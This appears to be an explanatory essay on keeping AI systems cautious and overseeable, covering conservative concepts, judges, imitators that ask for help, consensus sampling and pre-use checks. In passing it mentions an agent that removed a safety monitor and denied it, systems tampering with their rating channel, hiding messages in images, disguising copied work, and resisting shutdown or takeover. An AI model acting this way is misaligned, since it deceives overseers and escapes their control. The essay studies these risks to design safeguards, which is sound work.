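OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. In such situations, a conservative system would look for a precedent or stop. A precedent may not help much, since the usual way to do a job can still be wrong for the person who asked. A model could recognize this if it understood the person's purpose, but if it misunderstood, it could go further wrong than if it had done the usual thing.

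The Spec also addresses the weakness of approval as a guide. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in cases that people did not fully anticipate. OpenAI wants its model, which the Spec calls GPT, to consider how users might respond if they had relevant information or more time to think, which is close to the definition of acceptability. For example, GPT can point out to a user who is about to send an angry email that they might regret it later. But GPT should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. An estimate of acceptability gives GPT a reason to raise a concern, but the user still makes the choice.

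The Spec addresses harm through firm safety boundaries and attention to what Newsroom America calls the "foreseeable consequences" of a model's actions. Typicality would still be useful for consequences that neither OpenAI nor the model can foresee. The Spec's guidance on controlling and communicating side effects is a partial substitute, since it could limit some harms that nobody has named. Mowshowitz regrets that this guidance is now a default that users can explicitly override.

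Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so a model can't learn from them what to do in hard cases. Approved examples in general have this problem. If honesty, kindness and the user's wishes all favor the same reply in every example, a learner can't tell which should take priority when they conflict, just as it can't tell from Yudkowsky's seven numbers whether the rule is "odd" or "prime". Designers therefore need to include some approved examples that people found difficult, with the reasons for each decision.

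The Spec describes OpenAI's aims. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. A week earlier, OpenAI had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Most people would call that unacceptable, so the standard was not hard to know in that case.

### Whether a safe system has to be human-like

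The proposals so far use a human judgment of typicality, approval or excellence as the target to match. Carlsmith asks how closely an AI system needs to match people at all. His essay replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that very capable systems with such drives will cause a catastrophe.

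Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be strange, but that this alone doesn't imply catastrophe. Even a small error in a system's values could be disastrous if it reshaped the whole future according to them. But designers can aim for a system that follows instructions and rejects what Carlsmith calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world. Such a system only has to reject those options in the situations it actually meets. It could be motivated by "schmonesty", an invented concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some odd cases, and still be safe if it never meets a dangerous case where the two differ. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether some far-fetched act is honest and both be trustworthy.

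This relaxes the first premise of the argument for typicality. A filter doesn't need to reproduce every human rating. Rating a beagle as a more typical dog than a dachshund does no harm, but failing to flag a knife in a toy box may get someone hurt. Two filters that each disagree with people about 1% of plans can therefore differ greatly in safety, depending on which plans those are.

Human-likeness isn't sufficient either. Carlsmith points out that, on the traditional argument about AI risk, even a system with perfectly human ideals of honesty and virtue might find a way to take over that satisfied them all, if it had enough ways to choose from.

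Carlsmith gives two examples as evidence that strange systems can be reliable enough. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make but still recognize most unfamiliar photographs, and chatbots usually follow instructions in new situations. The evidence from image models is mixed, since DINOv3 handled odd combinations of objects well only after extra training. Carlsmith also grants that systems that could destroy the world must meet a much higher standard than image classifiers.

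The essay also uses "human-like" in a narrower sense than human typicality. For Carlsmith, a motivation is human-like if it is built from human concepts, so a machine that turned the planet into what people would call paperclips would have a human-like motivation, even though its behaviour would not be typical of humans. If Carlsmith is right, a system could be safe without fully sharing human concepts, but this doesn't show that it could safely do things people have never done.

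When a system's concepts are strange, people mainly lose the ability to predict it. If they know that a system means the same thing by "honest" as they do, they can guess how it will act in an untested case. Without that knowledge they have to rely on tests, and they can't safely test how a system behaves when it has a real chance to take over. Carlsmith thinks that trusting smarter-than-human systems with strange drives to turn down such a chance would be extremely dangerous, and that people should try hard to avoid having to do it.

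## Adding doubt, questions and checks

When a system finds an option unlike its examples, it can treat the difference as a sign that it may be mistaken. It can then ask someone about a strange burrito or test it first, and go ahead if the answer or result is good, whereas a strictly conservative system would refuse to make it.

### Unusual but clear, ordinary but doubtful

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept contain only unambiguously positive instances. Whether an instance qualifies then depends on whether every plausible rule accepts it, not on how typical it is.

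Suppose a system has learned from 50 cylindrical burritos, and someone asks for a square one, with the same tortilla folded around the same beans. A square burrito is atypical, but if the system's rules concern only ingredients, cooking and whether the result is safe to eat, it satisfies them all and so is unambiguous. If one rule mentions shape, a single question to the user will resolve the ambiguity, and the system can make square burritos from then on.

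The parable of the tanks contains the opposite case. A picture of an American tank on a sunny day is an ordinary picture of an ordinary tank, so a typicality filter would probably accept it. But the rules "American tank" and "dark picture" both fit every training example, and they classify this picture differently. Taylor and colleagues explain that an active learner, a program that chooses which examples people should label, could ask about a picture like this. The answer would eliminate the "dark picture" rule.

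KWIK learning (for "knows what it knows") is a stricter version. A KWIK learner answers only when all its plausible rules agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and a person supplies the answer. If the rules give yes-or-no answers and one of them is right, each question eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with N rules asks at most N − 1 questions. With the four rules for Yudkowsky's seven numbers, it would ask at most three questions. If the person said yes to 7 and no to 9, only the primes from 3 to 19 would remain.

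This guarantee fails if the right rule isn't among the candidates. Suppose the user meant every odd number except 17. Once the user has said yes to 7, the three remaining rules all accept 17, so the learner accepts it without asking. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK methods only for simple sets of rules. The number of answers needed by a variant that tolerates a missing rule could grow exponentially with the number of features.

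Poison raises the same difficulty. If none of a system's rules exclude ricin, the system will treat a burrito containing it as unambiguous. It will ask about the burrito only if it has kept a strict rule, such as "contains only what the examples contained". That rule also rejects a burrito with a new kind of cheese, so the system will ask about that too. Keeping more rules of this kind makes the system safer but more tiresome to use.

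### Does the learner need to be told to be careful?

In a comment on the burrito problem, Christiano (2016) argued that designers should not have to build in caution. Christiano felt "hopeless" about the case where designers have only examples and hope that the system will extend "burrito" as they intended. If they instead have a judge, a process they can run to decide whether something is a burrito, the system only has to avoid mistakes, and Christiano thought the learning algorithm could do that by itself. If the concept "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a system rewarded for burritos can learn it and make only things that fit it.

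A judge's scores can make a learner cautious. Suppose the judge gives 1 point for a good burrito and takes away 1,000 for a poisonous one. A familiar recipe with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being poisonous earns about 0.99 points on average, while a new one with a 1 in 100 chance loses about 9. A learner that maximizes its score will choose the familiar recipe, even though nobody told it to prefer familiar things.

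Yudkowsky disagreed about both situations. He thought generalizing conservatively from sample burritos should be much simpler than defining an ideal standard, which might have to cover every poison people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a judge that nobody could tamper with. A system might seize control of the channel that delivers its ratings, or use a poison the judge's builders didn't know about.

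Christiano replied that the key question was how much stronger the judge must be than the system making the burritos. Christiano agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but said the problem is "much less scary" if the judge only has to be modestly more powerful. The designers could judge 1% of the burritos and spend 50 times as many resources on judging each one as the system spent on making it, which would increase the total resources used by only half. Christiano thought this case more likely but was not certain, and said the biggest open problem for the approach was finding a strategy that lets such a judge win.

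Judging a random 1% of burritos can work well in training, where the system can't tell which ones the judge will examine. It protects less well against a disaster. If the system began making poisonous burritos after training, people would eat 99 of them on average before the judge examined one.

A judge can also miss something even when it is cleverer than the system it judges. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that is asked to write an original novel but copies an existing one, changing enough words to defeat a text search. A person would notice the copying at once by comparing the two books, but would first have to find the other book. In another example, a system hides encrypted messages in the fine details of cat pictures, and without the key even a more intelligent system can't distinguish them from random noise. Christiano had suggested that a system submit a report with its work,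 such as a list of the books that a story draws on. But nobody knew what the report should contain to reveal misbehaviour that the designers hadn't thought of.

How strong the judge must be therefore depends on the task. Christiano's position is most convincing for tasks like arithmetic, where mistakes are easier to find than to make, and Yudkowsky's for tasks where a bad result, such as an unknown poison, is easy to produce and hard to detect.

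### An imitator that asks for help

Helping an unsure system can be easier for people than judging its work. Someone who couldn't list every poison may still know how to make a safe burrito, and the system can hand the job over to that person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that hands over to a person when it is unsure.

The imitator keeps many models of the person it imitates and weights each by how well it fits the person's past actions. For each possible act, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible model gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to act instead. The table shows three plausible models of a cook choosing a filling.

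| Model | Beans (%) | Chicken (%) | Unknown powder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Lowest figure | 60 | 20 | 0 |

The lowest figures add up to 80%, so the imitator asks the cook the remaining 20% of the time. An imitator that averaged the three models would add the powder about 7% of the time. The cautious imitator never adds it, because two plausible models give it a probability of zero.

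The imitator asks when its models disagree, so it can still do something rare without asking if they agree about it. If every model predicts that the cook will make one square burrito in 1,000 orders, the imitator will make them at the same rate without asking.

A number α decides which models count as plausible. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all models that are at least as likely, including itself. If w is the weight that the true model of the person had at the start, the true model remains among the plausible ones forever with a probability of at least

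1 − α/w

With w at 1% and α at 0.01%, that is 99%. As long as the true model is included, the imitator never chooses an act by itself more often than the person would, so it never does anything the person would never do.

The guarantee is weaker for acts the person would rarely take. An act can happen because the imitator chooses it or because the person chooses it when asked. If the imitator asks 20% of the time, an act can be up to 1.2 times as likely as it would be if the person always chose, and these increases can multiply over many steps. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a limit on the probability of any bad event, but that limit falls slowly as the person becomes less likely to cause the event.

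They also limit how often the imitator asks. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, and there are A possible acts, then on average

Σ θₜ³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The total is finite, so questions must become rarer, but they need not stop. For example, an imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would have a finite total and still ask infinitely many questions. By step 10,000, it would ask 1% of the time.

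The limit on the number of questions is extremely loose. In a toy example, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, and it had about half a million models of the agent to consider. Clients would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes, but none did in 20 runs of 32,768 steps. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps that called for a recommendation. If all the models started with equal weight, the formula's limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ questions, which would have allowed one at every step. The theorem therefore shows only that questions eventually become rare. The evidence that they can become rare quickly comes from the toy example, where the true model was on the list.

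In 2024, Cohen and colleagues proposed this imitator to fix the failure of ordinary imitation under a KL limit. The imitator's probabilities are never higher than the person's as long as the true model is plausible, so a system within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

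No practical version was known in 2024. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the plausible ones, but Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to endorse this when a catastrophe was possible, unless there was a strong argument that the group covered all the relevant possibilities. The true model also has to be on the list, and designers have to choose α without knowing w.

### Progress since 2024

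As of October 2026, researchers were still working towards a practical version. Recent theory has clarified why a system needs help. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The system has no information to tell them apart, and trying one to find out could be a permanent mistake.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that a system can avoid this trap by asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations. Over time, it performs nearly as well as the mentor and asks less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. It recognizes unfamiliar situations by their distance from those it has already seen, so someone has to supply a suitable measure of distance. That brings back the problem of deciding which differences matter. The number of dimensions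 n matters too, because after T steps the limit on the average shortfall shrinks only in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Halving it takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a measure of distance. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it treat a large loss, −L, as possible. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it sees little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's forecast of its reward falls to −1 or below. If L is 999 and the agent otherwise expects the maximum reward of 1, the mentor takes over when the agent's estimate of the chance of permanent disaster reaches 0.2%.

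Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of these safety handovers has a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause an event with a short description. Each extra bit in the description doubles the L required, which also doubles the limit on handovers. The mentor has to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognize every dangerous one, so it needs much less ability than the ideal judge that worried Yudkowsky.

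The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to do things its mentors could never do. It might also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor might be unable to stop this. No computer can run the agent exactly.

In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) studies what happens when a learned model replaces the ideal one. One result is that, with a cautious threshold, the approximate agent never skips a handover the ideal agent would make. For example, if forecasts could be wrong by at most 0.2, the mentor should take over at −0.8 instead of −1. However, a small average error in training can hide a large error in a rare situation. An average of 0.01 bits could come from an error of 10 bits in a situation that occurs once in 1,000 cases, and a search may lead the agent there. Suwandi also shows that an approximate agent can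 make the right handover decisions and still fail to avoid a harmful event.

A related method already works on real models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines k models. The designers assume that at least s of them are safe, but don't know which ones.

1. Choose a model at random and have it produce an output.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
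3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the output with that probability.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

Suppose two of three models give a piece of sabotaged code a probability of one in a million, and the third gives it 50%. When s is 2, the method accepts that code only about six times in a million. In general, the risk of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

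Consensus sampling can stop harms that no judge could see in the output. In a test with 30 image requests, one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in each of its pictures. Choosing a source at random would produce such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never produced one, and it always gave an answer with R at 4 but gave none 37% of the time with R at 1. The test was small, and it was fairly easy because the source that hid the numbers gave its own pictures a probability of 100%, which made them stand out.

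Harmless models may also agree too rarely for the method to be useful, especially on long texts. If agreement fell by 1% with each token, only about 0.004% would remain after 1,000 tokens. The method is better suited to yes-or-no questions and tightly specified answers, such as chemical formulas. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always returns an answer after a limited number of rejections. This version is more convenient, but it can't signal doubt by withholding an answer.

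Models can agree on an unsafe answer. If they all learned from the childcare books of 1960, they would agree on putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Consensus sampling would also reject a brilliant answer that only one model could find. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because the lone model could be the malicious one.

### Showing unusual steps to the user

The original proposal on Arbital let the system show the user an unusual step, such as building a burrito with a nanomachine, before taking it. Arbital adds that this would have "the standard problems with user checking".

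The number of flags is likely to be one problem. Suppose a system takes 10,000 steps a day and flags 1% of them, and one flagged step in 1,000 is dangerous. The user will see 100 flags a day but a dangerous one only about every ten days, and few people would read the thousandth flag as carefully as the first.

The user also has to understand the step. Most people can say whether they mind a square burrito, but not whether a nanomachine will stop copying itself once its task is done. They may have to rely on an explanation from the system that proposed the step, and if that system was rewarded in training for winning approval, it may have learned to give reassuring explanations.

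A system that flags unusual steps will miss steps that look ordinary but still call for a question, such as the sunny American tank or the twelfth cash deposit of $9,000. It would be better to flag steps where plausible interpretations of the user's wishes conflict. One reader of the Arbital entry similarly suggested that if conservative concepts differ from ordinary classifiers at all, the difference must involve detecting ambiguity.

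### Extending a concept to new cases

Stuart Armstrong wants systems to extend their concepts when the world changes, rather than limit them to cases like their examples. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, he describes a system that learns from pictures in which smiling people always have "happy" written on them and unsmiling people always have "sad". Then the system gains the ability to change the words, and it produces unsmiling people labelled "happy". In Armstrong's approach, the system detects that the face and the word no longer match and generates several possible interpretations of its goal. A person could then choose whether the goal refers to the face or the word.

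It is hard to know how many candidates to generate. In another of Armstrong's examples, a system learns to tell pictures of a zero above another zero from pictures of a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the system could also tell the pictures apart by any curve of either digit. Armstrong's group found that unlabelled pictures help narrow the options. If the system is given many pictures of a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ and can ignore most of the other possibilities.

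Some concepts extend in only one sensible way, so a car in a new colour is still a car. Others split, as when the old idea of temperature led both to the physicist's definition and to the study of how hot or cold people feel. Armstrong also gives a moral example, the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. A system that kept to typical instances of "voter" in 1800 would have excluded women.

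This approach could work well with KWIK learning, which needs a good list of candidate rules. The system would act where all the extensions agree and ask where they differ. But it is less safe than conservatism if the list omits the right extension, because the system would then act confidently in unfamiliar situations with only wrong ideas of what people want. Armstrong believes that a system that understands the world well will usually not find it hard to identify the intended meaning, but writes, "I have not proven this result". He thinks that how easily human values can be extended is more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

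### When a check can replace familiarity

People trust familiar options because earlier uses have tested them. A check can provide similar evidence about an option nobody has tried. Suppose an atypical option gains 10 with a probability of 0.999 and loses 100,000 with a probability of 0.001. Its expected value is

0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100,000 = −90.01

Now suppose a free check catches 99% of the bad cases before they do harm and never rejects a good one:

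0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 8.99

A familiar option that gains 5 but has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100,000 is worth about 4.9. It is the better choice until the check is added, which makes the atypical option better.

The check has to catch at least 90% of the bad cases for the atypical option to be worth anything. If it also rejects half of the good cases, the value falls to about 4, and the familiar option is again the better choice. The size of the possible loss matters even more. If the loss were 100 million, the check would have to catch 99.99% of the bad cases for the atypical option to break even.

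For an unfamiliar option, the probability of 0.001 is also a guess. Without the check, the option is worth taking only if the true probability is below about 1 in 10,000. The check raises that limit to about 1 in 100, so the option would still be worth taking if the guess were almost ten times too low.

This calculation assumes that the system isn't searching for options that get past the check. Suppose 1,000 of a million options are bad, and the check misses ten of them. If bad options score higher than good ones, a system that takes the highest-scoring option that passes will always choose one of those ten and lose 100,000. If it chooses at random from the options that pass, the chance of a bad one is about 1 in 100,000, as the calculation assumes. A system that searches hard therefore needs a check with almost no errors.

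### Which fields have good checks

| Field | Check before use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer verifies every step of a proof | A mistake in how people stated the theorem |
| Software | Tests and expert review | Flaws that nobody looked for |
| New medicines | Laboratory tests, then trials that start with a few volunteers | Rare or slow side effects |
| Childcare advice | Small trials and comparisons between families | Harms that are rare or take years to appear |
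| Economic policy | Regional trials, where possible | Effects that appear only at full scale |

Mathematics comes closest to having an error-free check, so a proof that passes a computer check can be accepted however strange it is. The check covers only whether the theorem is true, not how someone might use it.

Software checks are quick and inexpensive, but their quality depends on what they test. The coding agents that wrote working programs with security flaws would have passed any test that covered only whether the programs worked. Medical checks are slower and more expensive, but they are still valuable because researchers can stop a trial after a few volunteers fall ill, before a strange molecule endangers many more people.

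Checks are weaker in childcare and economic policy, because results may take years to appear and many other things change in the meantime. A careful designer would give a system less freedom to depart from familiar practice in these areas, but familiar practice also needs continued checking, as the example of front sleeping shows.

The worst case is an action that people can't test on a small scale or undo. For example, even the first trial release of a machine that copies itself could be disastrous. A simulation would help only as far as its designers understood the machine. Without a good check, the system should not take the unusual action, even if all its models predict that it would probably be fine.
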